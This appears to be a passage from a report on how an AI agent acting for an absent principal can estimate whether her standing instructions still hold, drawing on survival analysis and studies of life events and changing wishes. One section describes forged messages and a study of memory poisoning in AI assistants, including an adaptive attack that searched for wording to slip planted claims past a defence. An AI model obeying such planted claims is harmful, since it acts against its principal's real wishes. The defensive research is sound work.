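Some of the agent's evidence comes from Ana's behaviour, which the hazard formula can't handle in the same way as a market crash. Her behaviour is an internal covariate, like a patient's blood pressure, because a change in her wishes can alter it. The crash is an external covariate, like air pollution in a study of asthma attacks. These terms come from Kalbfleisch and Prentice's textbook on survival analysis. *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data* divides external covariates into those that researchers can specify in advance, such as age, and those that depend on some process outside the person. A crash is of the second kind.

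Suppose the agent can see whether Ana opens the charity's monthly newsletter. She opens it in 80 percent of months while she supports the charity and in 20 percent after she has lost interest. At month 16, confidence is 0.756, and an ordinary month lowers it to 0.748. If she leaves the next newsletter unopened, Bayes' rule gives

0.748 × 0.2 / (0.748 × 0.2 + 0.252 × 0.8) = 0.426

A second unopened newsletter lowers confidence to 0.15. If she had opened the first one, confidence would have risen to 0.92.

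An agent would get 0.719 if it treated the first unopened newsletter as an external event with a hazard ratio of 5 for that month. It would miss most of the evidence, because the unopened newsletter is mainly a sign of an earlier change.

The calculation that gives 0.426 uses a simple joint model of how Ana's wish changes and how her behaviour depends on that wish. A fuller version could also let behaviour affect the wish, since someone who stops reading about a charity may come to care less about it.

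Forecasts need a joint model too. *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data* warns against fixing the future path of an internal covariate and then predicting when the outcome will happen. The agent can reasonably calculate what its confidence would be if the market crashed in month 20. But if it assumes that Ana will open every newsletter until month 24, it has already assumed that she will probably still support the charity. It should simulate her wish and her newsletter reading together, month by month.

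Joint models can be difficult to estimate, and Andersen and colleagues also mention concerns about their robustness. They describe a simpler alternative called landmarking. Researchers choose a date, take everyone who has not yet had the outcome, and predict what happens next from each person's history up to then. Ana's agent could use such a prediction only if it knew that her wish still held on the chosen date, so it could start from her last confirmation but not from an arbitrary month during her absence.

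### False and planted reports

The false reports in the first example were honest mistakes. Someone who wants Ana's flat sold cheaply could also send the agent a forged letter about her plans, or a fake death notice. If such attempts raised the share of months with a false report from 0.5 to 5 percent, the probability that a report of her mother's death is true would fall from 65 to 15 percent. Careful wording shouldn't reassure the agent, because a forger can copy it. Checking the official register of deaths would give better evidence, as long as the agent looks up the register independently instead of following a link in the message.

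*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies a related problem in AI memory. An assistant has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations, then reads that the user now wants short summaries. This could be a real change, a preference for one setting, a sarcastic remark, or an instruction that an attacker hid in a document.

Many systems judge such a message by its source and by how long ago they last saw evidence for the old preference. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these two features. Let d measure how different planted messages must look from real changes on those features, from 0 for a perfect imitation to 1 for messages that the rule can always tell apart. Against the most effective attacker,

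rate of accepting planted claims + rate of rejecting real changes ≥ 1 − d

If d is 0.3, a rule that rejects only 20 percent of real changes must accept at least half of the planted claims.

CAPTURE also uses the user's interaction history. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit a preference to one setting, replace it, ask the user, or quarantine the new claim. It stores a quarantined claim without acting on it and discards it after 14 days unless other evidence supports it.

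Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with simpler methods on 480 simulated conversations kept out of training. They also ran an adaptive attack, using a copy of the released system to search for wording that would get past it.

| Method | Real changes followed | Planted claims that succeeded | Planted claims that succeeded in the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested |
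| Accept only statements from the user's own channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

Under the adaptive attack, CAPTURE was no safer than the simple source rule, though it was better at following real changes. Much of its advantage came from the training labels. A more conventional model trained on the same labels followed 82.1 percent of real changes and let through 15.9 percent of planted claims in the ordinary test.

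The source rule did worst when users pasted an attacker's text into the conversation. It let through 43.6 percent of these claims, compared with 17.5 percent for CAPTURE. Ana's agent could make the same mistake if her sister, whom it trusts, forwarded a fake death notice in good faith.

CAPTURE would need changes before it could work for Ana. It assumes that attackers cannot impersonate the user or tamper with the answers to its questions, which is a strong assumption when the user is far away. Its 14-day quarantine could end before a letter reached her. Its definition of a real change also excludes changes the user never expresses, so it was not built to detect that Ana has silently lost interest in the charity.

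### The privacy cost of monitoring

An agent that watches for events has to collect information about its principal's life. To notice Ana's bereavement early, it might read her messages, follow her relatives online and keep notes on her mother's health. Her mother and friends never agreed to this. Records of where Ana goes and what she reads are especially revealing, because they show far more than whether she still supports a charity. Anyone who broke into the agent's records would get all of this information.

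Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of memory is inherently sensitive. CAPTURE's reference version stores it locally, under pseudonyms, and lets users see, correct and delete each entry. It is also set up not to keep guesses about protected attributes, which usually include religion and ethnicity. This rule reduces accuracy, because an agent that follows it might not be able to record that Ana had joined a church, which could change how she wants to give.

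The agent can limit the intrusion by watching only for events that could alter a decision. News about the company is public, so the agent can follow the shares without watching Ana. If her wish to give to the charity were normally very stable, learning of the bereavement would barely lower the agent's confidence that the wish still held, so the agent would have little reason to read her private messages. When an event matters, the agent can often record just its date and type, and delete the message that revealed it. Ana could also have decided before she left which sources the agent may read, and accepted that it would sometimes miss a change.

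## Measured changes in traits, values and everyday preferences

The hazard ratios for Ana's instructions are guesses. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people through weddings, job losses and bereavements, but few have checked whether a particular wish changed. Most have measured personality traits, which are much broader than a wish to give to one charity. Others have measured values, everyday preferences or support for a political party, which are closer to a particular wish.

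### Personality traits

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness to new experiences. They express changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If everyone's openness fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about 2 percent of people would drop from above the old average to below it. If it fell by 0.5, about 19 percent would.

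*Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) combines 44 studies, with 89 samples and 121,187 participants, that measured people before and after one of ten life events, on average about two and a half years apart. Of those participants, 84,711 come from a single Norwegian study of mothers that measured only self-esteem, so the estimates for other traits rest on far fewer people. The estimates of how traits change after a divorce come from fewer than 1,000.

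Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, analyzed the original data from seven long-running surveys of 196,256 people in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. They used the same method for each survey, comparing each person's trait scores one and two years before an event, and at several points after it, with that person's scores at other times.

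The table lists the statistically significant trait changes from both analyses, in standard deviations. It leaves out changes of 0.01 or less and shows the larger figure where a trait changed in more than one year.

| Event | 44-study meta-analysis, before to after | Seven-survey analysis |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship | Conscientiousness +0.15 | Extraversion +0.04 (year before) |
| Marriage | Openness −0.18 | Agreeableness +0.05, conscientiousness +0.06 (two years before); openness −0.05 (year after) |
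| Birth of a child | Extraversion −0.10 | Openness −0.09 (year after) |
| Separation | None | Agreeableness +0.08 (two years after) |
| Divorce | Conscientiousness +0.10 | Conscientiousness −0.09 (year before); agreeableness +0.08 (year after) |
| Death of a spouse | None | Emotional stability −0.11 (year before); extraversion −0.08 (year after) |
| Graduation | Emotional stability +0.16 | Openness +0.05 (year before) |
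| First or new job | Conscientiousness +0.28 | Conscientiousness +0.05, agreeableness +0.03, emotional stability +0.03 (year after) |
| Unemployment | Emotional stability +0.10, conscientiousness −0.06 | Emotional stability −0.06 (year before) |
| Retirement | None | None |

In both analyses, openness falls after marriage and conscientiousness rises after people start a job. Emotional stability also rises in both when graduation and new jobs are pooled as gains at work. The results otherwise have little in common. Haehner and colleagues derived 25 predictions from the earlier meta-analysis and found no significant relationship overall between those predictions and their own results.

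Timing may explain some of the disagreement, including the two apparently contradictory results for divorce. If conscientiousness dips in the year before a divorce and then recovers, a study that first measures people during the dip will record a rise. The same could be true of emotional stability and unemployment, in which case an agent that read only the before-and-after figures would wrongly conclude that losing a job makes people calmer.

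The effects are also small. In the analysis by Haehner and colleagues, the significant changes in the Big Five averaged 0.05 standard deviations, and most effects were negligible more than two years after the event. Life satisfaction changed more, falling by 0.47 in the year after a spouse's death. But a bereaved person who is less satisfied with life may still want their money to go where it went before.

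Another weakness is that two thirds of the samples in the meta-analysis had no comparison group of people who did not experience the event. Young adults tend to become more conscientious as they age, and many start their first job during those years, so some of the job's apparent effect may be due to ageing. Bühler and colleagues checked this on 130 effects they could calculate both ways. The average size, ignoring direction, was 0.101 without the comparison group and 0.088 with it. They concluded that the two methods give consistent results, but the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.54, so a comparison group can still change individual estimates substantially.

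Haehner and colleagues included people who had not experienced the event, but only to estimate how traits change with age, and did not directly compare them with people who had. Neither analysis covers the death of a parent or a move to another city, so this work gives Ana's agent no direct estimate for either event.

### Circumstances that alter the effect

Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, compared four reviews of this research, including the two above. They found that no effect appeared in all four reviews, but five appeared in three: higher conscientiousness and emotional stability after starting work, higher openness and agreeableness after divorce, and higher extraversion after starting a relationship. Even these effects can be tiny. In the seven-survey analysis, the lasting rise in openness after divorce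 was 0.01 standard deviations.

Their own study surveyed 623 people three times, two years apart, and collected ratings of each participant from up to three people who knew them. It covered 21 kinds of event and six traits, and confirmed only the two effects for divorce, which it measured as the loss of a close relationship.

The other effects depended on who experienced the event and how they experienced it. Extraversion fell after a serious personal failure, more steeply in older people. It rose more after people started a new stage of work or education if they saw the change as positive. Moving house raised openness only in people who had moved in both halves of the study. After someone entered a close relationship, their friends and relatives rated them as less conscientious at the next survey, but this effect later reversed.

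Most effects appeared either in self-ratings or in ratings by others, but not both. The fall in extraversion after a failure was one of the few exceptions. Almost all earlier research used only self-ratings, so some of its findings may be about how people see themselves after an event.

Some of this variety is probably noise. Oeltjen and Kandler estimated 20 effects for each of 126 combinations of event and trait, or about 2,500 in total. With the 95 percent intervals they used, roughly 126 of these would appear to differ from zero even if no event had any effect. They also knew only that an event had happened sometime in the previous two years, so they could not detect a reaction that lasted a few months.

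A less certain result is that people who felt more in control of a relocation showed steeper rises in agreeableness and two other traits. If that is right, moving for her new post could affect Ana differently depending on whether she chose the move or her employer imposed it. This effect would be separate from what we can infer from her choice about her earlier wishes.

### Values

Values such as security, tradition or helping others are closer to basic wishes than traits are. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured values at least twice, and sorted the values into four groups: conservation (tradition, conformity and security), openness to change, self-enhancement (such as power and achievement) and self-transcendence (concern for others).

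Their average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, several times the typical change in a trait. But almost 98 percent of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average does not describe any particular event. For conservation values, the estimates ranged from 0.22 for emigration to 0.94 for war and terrorism, though the estimate for war and terrorism came from only three samples.

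The passage of time is a bigger problem. Pop and David included studies in which nothing in particular happened between the two measurements and listed time as a separate cause of change.

| Group of values | Time alone | Education | Emigration | Economic events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Openness to change | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
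| Self-transcendence | 0.37 | 0.31 | Not reported | 0.20 |

In most of these comparisons, values changed at least as much with time alone as with the event. The figures for economic events come from only two samples each. The studies also covered periods of different lengths, so the table can't show that education slows change. It also gives an agent no basis for a hazard ratio above 1 for education or emigration, because the ordinary rate of change could account for all the change measured in those groups.

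The direction of the changes is unclear too. All the effects in the table are positive, but the theory of values that Pop and David use predicts that openness to change tends to become less important to someone as conservation becomes more important. They tested for change without predicting its direction, so it is safer to read their figures as amounts of change. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 5.847 for war and attributes it to small samples and mixed age groups, but its table gives the same number as the test statistic, so this is probably a copying error.

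### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

The most relevant data on specific preferences come from a study of 160 people, which Li and colleagues ran to set how often the preferences of simulated users in HorizonBench should change. In seven surveys over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart, participants used a seven-point scale to rate the same 52 preferences, on matters such as spicy food, crowds, exercise, risk and planning. They also predicted their later ratings.

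In each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks. They listed and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The full dataset has 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

Li and colleagues analyzed the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings from both surveys. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points in either direction. By this definition, 17.5 percent of events changed preferences (95 percent confidence interval: 13.2 to 21.9 percent). The share depends heavily on how large a move must be to count.

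| Smallest move that counts | Share of events with two to five such moves | Average number of ratings moved | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

Someone could cite this study as evidence that events change preferences 70 percent or 7 percent of the time, depending on how large a shift counts as a change. The best threshold for an agent depends on the instruction. A donor would rarely cancel over a one-point drop in enthusiasm for a charity, but probably would over a four-point drop.

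The 17.5 percent is also the chance that several of six preferences moved, while an agent usually needs the chance that one particular preference moved. On average, 2.61 of the six moved in the events that met the definition, so these moves make up 0.175 × 2.61 / 6, or about 7.6 percent, of all the linked ratings. The true share of large moves is somewhat higher, because the definition excludes events after which only one rating moved or all six did.

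### Why 17.5 percent is not a hazard ratio

A hazard ratio compares people who have had an event with people who have not, and the 17.5 percent covers only people who have. Suppose that in two weeks without a planned event, 5 percent of people would show the same pattern of large moves. Assuming a constant hazard over each two-week period, the hazard ratio would be

ln(1 − 0.175) / ln(1 − 0.05) = 3.75

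If 15 percent of people would show the pattern without an event, the ratio would be 1.18. At 17.5 percent, the ratio would be 1, meaning the event made no difference.

Inconsistent answers could produce many of these moves. Suppose 5 percent of ratings shift by three points or more, independently of each other, because people misread the scale or answer in a different mood. Then about 3 percent of events would count as changing preferences, even though nobody's preferences had changed. If 12 percent of ratings shifted this way, about 16 percent of events would count, which is almost all of the published figure.

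The dataset may allow a fair comparison, because some planned events were delayed or cancelled and participants still rated the linked preferences before and after. The main calculation excludes these cases. If large changes in ratings were nearly as common after cancelled events as after completed ones, the events probably had little effect. The comparison would be imperfect, since a cancelled trip can also change someone's plans. Participants also kept rating the linked preferences in later surveys, so researchers could check whether the changes lasted.

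Even a well-estimated ratio from these data would be a poor guide for Ana. The events were new experiences that participants had planned, unlike a bereavement. Participants chose preferences that they expected the event to affect, so the results are weak evidence about wishes with no obvious link to the event. All but one of the 160 participants were under 40, 80 percent were single, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. Preferences about food or crowds may also change more easily than a decision to keep a flat.

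### Support for a political party

A voting intention is more like one of Ana's instructions than a rating is, because a person either supports a party or does not. In *(When) Do Critical Life Events Push People to the Populist Radical Right?*, Voorpostel, Kuhn and Monsch (2020) used a Swiss survey in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly to study support for the Swiss People's Party, a right-wing populist party. Their data covered eleven years between 2002 and 2017, and about 12 percent of answers favoured the party.

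Support rose by 2.5 percentage points after a separation, 2.7 after a job loss and 2.6 after a health crisis, compared with the same people's answers at other times. The result for health crises is less certain because it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The separation analysis followed about 10,000 people. An earlier Swiss study by the same group, published in 2018, also found a rise after separation, but a British study of party preference found no effect.

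A given person became more likely to support the party after separating, even though separated people were less likely to support it than other people were (8.9 percent, compared with 12.3 percent of those still with a partner or not yet separated). An agent that copied the views of typical separated people would therefore have changed its principal's recorded vote in the wrong direction.

Voorpostel and colleagues could not explain the rise, which barely changed when they adjusted for changes in income, trust in government, and views on immigration, welfare and gender roles. The predicted change after a separation varied somewhat with what people already believed, from a fall of about 1 point among those who firmly rejected the idea that young children suffer when their mothers work to a rise of about 6 points among those who fully agreed with it. But this was one of 21 such combinations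 they tested, and only three were significant.

They also tested the death of a household member or someone close and found no effect on party preference. This is the closest result to Ana's situation in any of these studies. It suggests that bereavement does not push people as a group towards this party, but it can't rule out changes in individual wishes.

Even where support rose, the figures don't show how many people changed their minds. Suppose 1,000 people separate, and the number who support the party rises from 120 to 145. It could be that 25 people started supporting it and nobody stopped. It could also be that 85 people started and 60 stopped, so that 145 people changed their minds, including half of the original supporters. An agent whose principal had recorded support for the party would want to know how many of the original supporters stopped.

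### Small averages and large individual changes

Changes in traits and values can cancel out in the same way. Suppose that losing a parent makes 12 percent of donors one standard deviation more attached to their charity and another 12 percent one standard deviation less attached. The average stays the same, though almost a quarter of donors have changed. Ana might become devoted to the town where her mother lived, or want nothing more to do with it.

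The meta-analysis by Bühler and colleagues gives an idea of how much individuals move. Where studies reported it, the correlation between people's scores before and after an event averaged 0.64. If the spread of scores stays the same, the changes in individual scores then have a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.64)) = 0.85

This figure is many times larger than the average effects in the table of traits, but much of it is measurement error. If the questionnaires were about as reliable as those in Oeltjen and Kandler's study, roughly half a standard deviation of real change would remain. People also change without any major event, so the figure is mostly evidence of how much they change anyway. It shows that individual scores can change a lot while the average hardly changes, but not that events cause the change.

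Researchers can look for hidden reactions by checking whether people differ more from each other after an event. In the donor example, the standard deviation would rise by about 11 percent if the changes were unrelated to how attached people were before. Oeltjen and Kandler ran this kind of test. After a serious conflict, people's conscientiousness fell on average in the long term and also became more varied. After an improvement at work, people rated themselves as more extraverted and became more alike. Overall, differences between people grew slightly more often than they shrank, whereas an earlier study that Oeltjen and Kandler cite found that people almost always became more alike, except after health events.

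This test can also miss changes. If the keenest donors lose interest while the least keen become devoted, the spread of attachment may stay the same even though many wishes have changed.

Because the average changes are small but some individual changes are large, the agent can't justify ignoring Ana's bereavement or assuming that it has changed her wishes. The agent also has good reason not to guess the direction of any change. It would be a mistake to reduce her gift because bereaved people on average become slightly less extraverted, or to increase it because some become more generous.

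The agent can try a range of ratios for the size of the effect and see whether its decision changes. If it leaves out the move, raising the bereavement's ratio from 1 to 4 lowers its confidence in the gift at month 16 from 0.852 to 0.712.

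## Measured changes in medical directives and wills

Of the documents researchers have tracked over time, medical directives and wills are the most like Ana's standing instructions. The writer expects someone else to act on them, perhaps years later, and amending them takes some effort. Dutch and American studies give rough figures for how often people ordinarily revise a written wish and how much a bereavement raises that rate.

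### Dutch directives after a life event

Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed 5,726 people in the Netherlands who already had a directive, sending them questionnaires every 18 months from 2005 to 2011 (*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*). The participants belonged to two associations that supply standard forms. Right to Die-NL offers several, including refusals of treatment, do-not-resuscitate orders and advance requests for euthanasia. The Dutch Patient Association, a Christian organisation, offers only a "wish-to-live statement", which asks for proper care and rules out any act to end life.

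In four of the questionnaires, van Wijmen and colleagues asked whether people had experienced a life event in the past 18 months, such as a change in their own health, a death, the birth of a grandchild or a new partner. Almost two thirds had experienced one by the 2007 questionnaire. Only people who reported an event then answered whether their views or preferences about the end of life had changed. The table gives the range for this group over the four periods.

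| Answer | Right to Die-NL | Dutch Patient Association |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences unchanged or stronger | 96.8–97.5% | 97.4–98.1% |
| In doubt | 1.4–1.9% | 1.1–1.6% |
| Preferences changed | 1.2–1.6% | 0.4–1.1% |
| Amended a directive or added one | 6.3–10.1% | Form cannot be amended |

About six times as many Right to Die-NL members revised their directives as reported a change in their preferences. Van Wijmen and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Some members may have been making their existing wording more precise. The questionnaire counted a stronger preference as stable, so a member who tightened the wording for that reason would appear in both the first and last rows. Right to Die-NL also published new versions of its forms during the study, and members may have filled them in without changing their minds. And because the question asked about preferences in general, someone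 could truthfully answer "no change" after changing their mind about one treatment.

People may also be poor judges of whether they have changed. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, some participants expected their preferences to stay the same but gave different answers in later questionnaires, while others expected to change and didn't. In a review of 39 studies, *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) note that false memories of earlier preferences are surprisingly common. Most research on this subject avoids the problem by asking about the same treatments repeatedly and comparing the answers. Van Wijmen and colleagues accept that their method may somewhat overstate stability.

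An agent's confidence that a principal's wishes still hold depends heavily on which measure of change it uses. Over the four periods, an average of about 1.3 percent of these Right to Die-NL members said their preferences had changed, and about 8 percent revised a directive. If the hazard is constant, the monthly rates are −ln(1 − 0.013) / 18 = 0.0007 and −ln(1 − 0.08) / 18 = 0.0046. After 24 months, confidence would be 0.983 at the lower rate and 0.895 at the higher one.

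Ana's agent needs to know how often people's wishes change, and neither rate quite measures that. The higher rate includes people who signed a new form but wanted the same things. It also leaves out people who changed their minds but never amended the document, and this case should worry the agent most.

### From an odds ratio to a hazard ratio

Van Wijmen and colleagues conclude that life events were unrelated to unstable preferences, but only people who had an event answered the question about changed preferences. Without answers from people who had no event, a hazard ratio can't be calculated. The 13-week study of planned events has the same limitation.

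The data on revisions do allow a comparison. After adjusting for age, education, health and relations with children, the odds of revising a directive were 1.3 times as high for members who had lost a loved one (95 percent confidence interval: 1.1 to 1.6). To convert this to a hazard ratio, the agent needs the chance that a member without a bereavement revises a directive in 18 months. Van Wijmen and colleagues do not publish that figure, but 8 percent is a reasonable stand-in. The calculation is then:

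odds without a bereavement = 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.0870

odds with a bereavement = 1.3 × 0.0870 = 0.1130

probability with a bereavement = 0.1130 / 1.1130 = 0.1016

monthly hazard without a bereavement = −ln(1 − 0.08) / 18 = 0.00463

monthly hazard with a bereavement = −ln(1 − 0.1016) / 18 = 0.00595

hazard ratio = 0.00595 / 0.00463 = 1.28

Applying the same steps to the confidence interval gives hazard ratios of 1.10 to 1.56. The stand-in figure has little effect on the result, since starting from 5 percent instead of 8 gives a ratio of 1.29.

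A ratio of 1.28 has very little effect on confidence, which after 18 months would be 0.898 instead of 0.920. If one of Ana's wishes had this baseline and her mother died in month 10, confidence in it at month 24 would be 0.878, compared with 0.895 if her mother had lived.

The true ratio just after a death is probably higher, because the study counted someone as bereaved whether the death came 17 months before the questionnaire or the week before. Suppose the deaths were spread evenly over the period and the effect lasts six months. The average bereaved member would have spent five of the 18 months under the effect, so the hazard ratio during those months would have to be about 2 to produce the published result. Even with that ratio, confidence at month 16 would fall only from 0.929 to 0.903. The choice between the two measures of change makes more than three times as much difference, though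 over a longer period.

### Which events went with revision

The table gives the odds ratios for revising a directive among Right to Die-NL members, first for each factor alone and then in the final model. Van Wijmen and colleagues built that model by removing the weakest factors one at a time until all the remaining factors were statistically significant.

| Event or state of health | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio in the final model |
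|---|---|---|
| Death of a loved one | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Change in own health | 1.3 | Not included |
| Change in a loved one's health | 1.2 | Not included |
| New partner, or birth of a child or grandchild | 0.8 (not significant) | Not included |
| Health much worse than 18 months ago | 2.1 | Not included |
| Health now less than good | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Bereavement was the only life event left in the final model. Members who said their health was much worse had twice the odds of revising, but this association was no longer significant once the model included their current health. So an agent that knows its principal is in poor health may gain little from learning that it recently got worse. Members on bad terms with some or all of their children were also more likely to revise (odds ratio 1.4), perhaps because the family might otherwise speak for them.

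Bereavement also raised the odds that people discussed their directives, by a factor of 1.4 with family and 1.2 with a doctor. Even so, roughly a third of Right to Die-NL members spoke to nobody about their directive in a typical 18-month period. A principal's relatives may therefore know about a change that was never written down, but if they mention none, that is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

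Little other research exists to check the result for bereavement. Robinson and colleagues found only eight studies that measured older people's end-of-life preferences before and after a specific event or change in circumstances, and none concerned a death in the family. Four concerned treatment for depression, two enrolment in a hospice, one a hospital admission and one new financial constraints.

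### Worsening health

There is more evidence on health, but it is less consistent. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) used the US Health and Retirement Study, which interviews a national sample of people over 50 every two years. It tracked whether people said they had asked to limit treatment in a living will, a written treatment directive. Of 5,646 older adults, 700 (12.4 percent) changed their answer at some point. Lou and colleagues give the period as eight years, though the interviews ran from 2012 to 2018. If everyone took part for six years, the hazard of changing an answer was about 0.0018 a month. It would be higher if many people took part for less time.

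Compared with others, people whose pain had worsened had 3.77 times the odds of changing their request from standard to limited treatment, and 0.63 times the odds of changing it from limited to standard. Such changes are rare, so these odds ratios are close to hazard ratios.

An agent should therefore not apply one ratio for "worse pain" to every medical instruction. Suppose both switches have a baseline hazard of 0.0018 a month and the worse pain lasts two years. Confidence in a request for standard treatment falls to 0.850, compared with 0.958 without the pain. Confidence in a request to limit treatment rises to 0.973, because the pain gives the person another reason to keep it. The ratios are uncertain, since Lou and colleagues tested five measures of health and report only that these two results were significant at the 5 percent level.

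Seriously ill patients change their minds much more often. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients with conditions such as advanced cancer and heart failure. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

The share of patients who changed their preferences depends partly on how often researchers asked. Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each extra assessment was associated with a 7-percentage-point rise in that share. The length of the study made no significant difference. Frequent interviews can detect real changes that later reverse, but they also record more mistaken answers. Suppose no patient's preference ever changes but one answer in ten is wrong. Then 18 percent of patients will appear to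 change at least once over two interviews, and 41 percent over five.

An agent needs to know whether the wish today matches the record, which is slightly different from whether the wish has been stable. A patient who switched to wanting intensive care in March and switched back in April counts as unstable in this review, although an instruction from January would be right again by May. An agent that treated the review's figures as the share of records that are out of date would therefore be too doubtful.

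The reviewed studies found conflicting effects of declining health. In one, patients with poor well-being were less likely to change their preferences about where to die, while in another they were more likely to switch to preferring an institution. Patients' understanding of their illness predicted change more consistently. In three of the four studies that tested it, patients with an inaccurate idea of their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. None of the studies that tested age or gender found a link. Van Wijmen and colleagues describe similarly mixed results in earlier research. Many studies found no link between declining health and changed preferences, some found that people wanted more treatment as their health declined, and others found that they wanted less.

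Healthy people also revise their priorities. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, asked 52 Swedish adults, most of them retired and in good health, to rank the ten statements that would matter most to them at the end of life. Participants chose from 37 printed cards and could add their own. When they repeated the exercise 5.5 to 12 months later, the median participant kept 60 percent of their choices, compared with about 27 percent expected from picking ten printed cards at random. Changes in health did not explain who kept more, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

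People's reasons were more stable than the statements they chose. Someone might choose a different statement but give the same explanation, as we would expect if basic wishes last longer than the derived wishes that serve them. This is another reason for a principal to record why they gave an instruction.

### After a hospital stay

The clearest evidence on hospital stays comes from the ADVANCE project's before-and-after comparison, which found that people's wish for treatment dropped temporarily after a stay. Other studies suggest that a stay can also strengthen a preference or change one that isn't about treatment. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients with advanced cancer who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home.

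*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* interviewed 82 frail older patients, with a median age of 84, up to three times over six months. The patients rated the importance of six aims of care from 0 to 4, and a rating counted as stable if it moved by no more than one point. By that measure, 61 percent had a stable view of how important it was to extend their lives, compared with 80 to 86 percent for the other five aims, such as comfort and independence. But when asked which aim mattered most, 82 percent changed their answer between interviews.

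Someone who cares strongly about comfort, independence and staying out of hospital can easily rank a different one first each time they are asked. An agent should therefore rely more on a principal's instruction that something matters than on a ranking that puts it first. Ana's wish to support her town may outlast her choice of which local charity comes first.

In longer interviews with 17 of the patients, both good and bad experiences of care tended to reinforce existing preferences, unless the experience changed how patients saw their own health. Patients who had disliked hospital became more certain that they wanted to avoid it.

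Supporting the people close to him had been extremely important to one man in his nineties, but it became less important after his wife died. As with Ana's payments for her mother's care, the person he most wanted to support was gone. We can't tell from a single case how common this is. All the patients joined the study after an acute illness, with no earlier answers for comparison, so an agent can't get a hazard ratio for the illness itself from the results.

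### Charitable gifts in wills

The evidence on wills is closer to Ana's charity gift. James (2020), in *The Emerging Potential of Longitudinal Empirical Research in Estate Planning*, used the Health and Retirement Study to track whether older Americans had included a charity in a will or trust. Among people aged 70 and over who had, and who answered the same question ten years later, only 55 percent still included a charity. When James repeated the calculation for seven overlapping ten-year periods, the share was always between 51 and 61 percent.

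If the hazard is constant, this gives a baseline of

−ln(0.55) / 120 = 0.0050 a month

This is close to the Dutch rate of 0.0046 for revising a directive. The agreement is partly luck, because the Dutch figure counts revisions of any kind and James counts only people who no longer report any charity. Someone who switched charities or cut the amount by 90 percent would still count as unchanged. But some people may have answered wrongly in one of the interviews, which would make plans look less stable than they were.

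The figure suggests that the baseline hazard of 0.01 a month in the charity gift example may be about twice too high, although people may reconsider a monthly payment more often than a bequest, which costs nothing during the donor's lifetime. With a baseline of 0.005, if Ana's bereavement tripled the hazard for six months, it would lower confidence at month 16 from 0.923 to 0.869.

People also add charities late in life. In American interviews, 61 percent of those whose estates gave money to charity had said at some point in their last five years that their plans included none. In Australian records, more than three quarters of the money left to charity came from wills signed at age 80 or later, and most of it came from wills signed within five years of death. Signing dates alone would exaggerate how late people decide, because a new will can repeat an old gift, but the American interviews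 confirm that many people did add charities late in life.

James's earlier paper, *Health, Wealth, and Charitable Estate Planning* (2009), compared the same people's answers over time to find what accompanied these changes. People tended to add a charity when their wealth or self-rated health improved, and to drop one after the birth of a first grandchild or after they stopped donating. In the Dutch study, people were not more likely to revise a treatment directive after a birth or a new partner. A grandchild is a possible heir but has no obvious bearing on whether someone wants resuscitation, so an agent should expect a grandchild's birth to matter for a will but not for a treatment directive.

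When a principal stops donating, the agent should not assume that they have lost interest. Among people who left money to charity, 57 percent were giving at least $1,000 a year when they were 17 or 18 years from death, but only 39 percent gave that much in their last two years. Over the same period, the share who volunteered at least two hours a week fell from 37 to 11 percent, and scores on a 20-word memory test fell from 10.5 to 7.3. James warns that if charities lose touch with older supporters who stop giving, they may do so just as those supporters are making their final decisions.

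James reports no separate effect of bereavement on charitable gifts. *Older Adults' Relationship Trajectories and Estate Planning* found that people widowed during the study had higher odds of estate planning than those who stayed married, and that the effect was larger for women. A will that leaves everything to a spouse needs replacing when the spouse dies, even if the writer's other wishes are the same, so the finding does not imply that widowed people had changed their minds about who should inherit.

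The result also shows why an agent should not judge the effect of widowhood by comparing widowed and married people at a single moment. In James's analysis of the 2016 interviews, widowed people were about 3 percentage points less likely to have a will or trust than otherwise similar married people. An agent that relied on this comparison might wrongly expect widowhood to discourage planning. The same kind of comparison would be misleading in the Swiss survey of party support.

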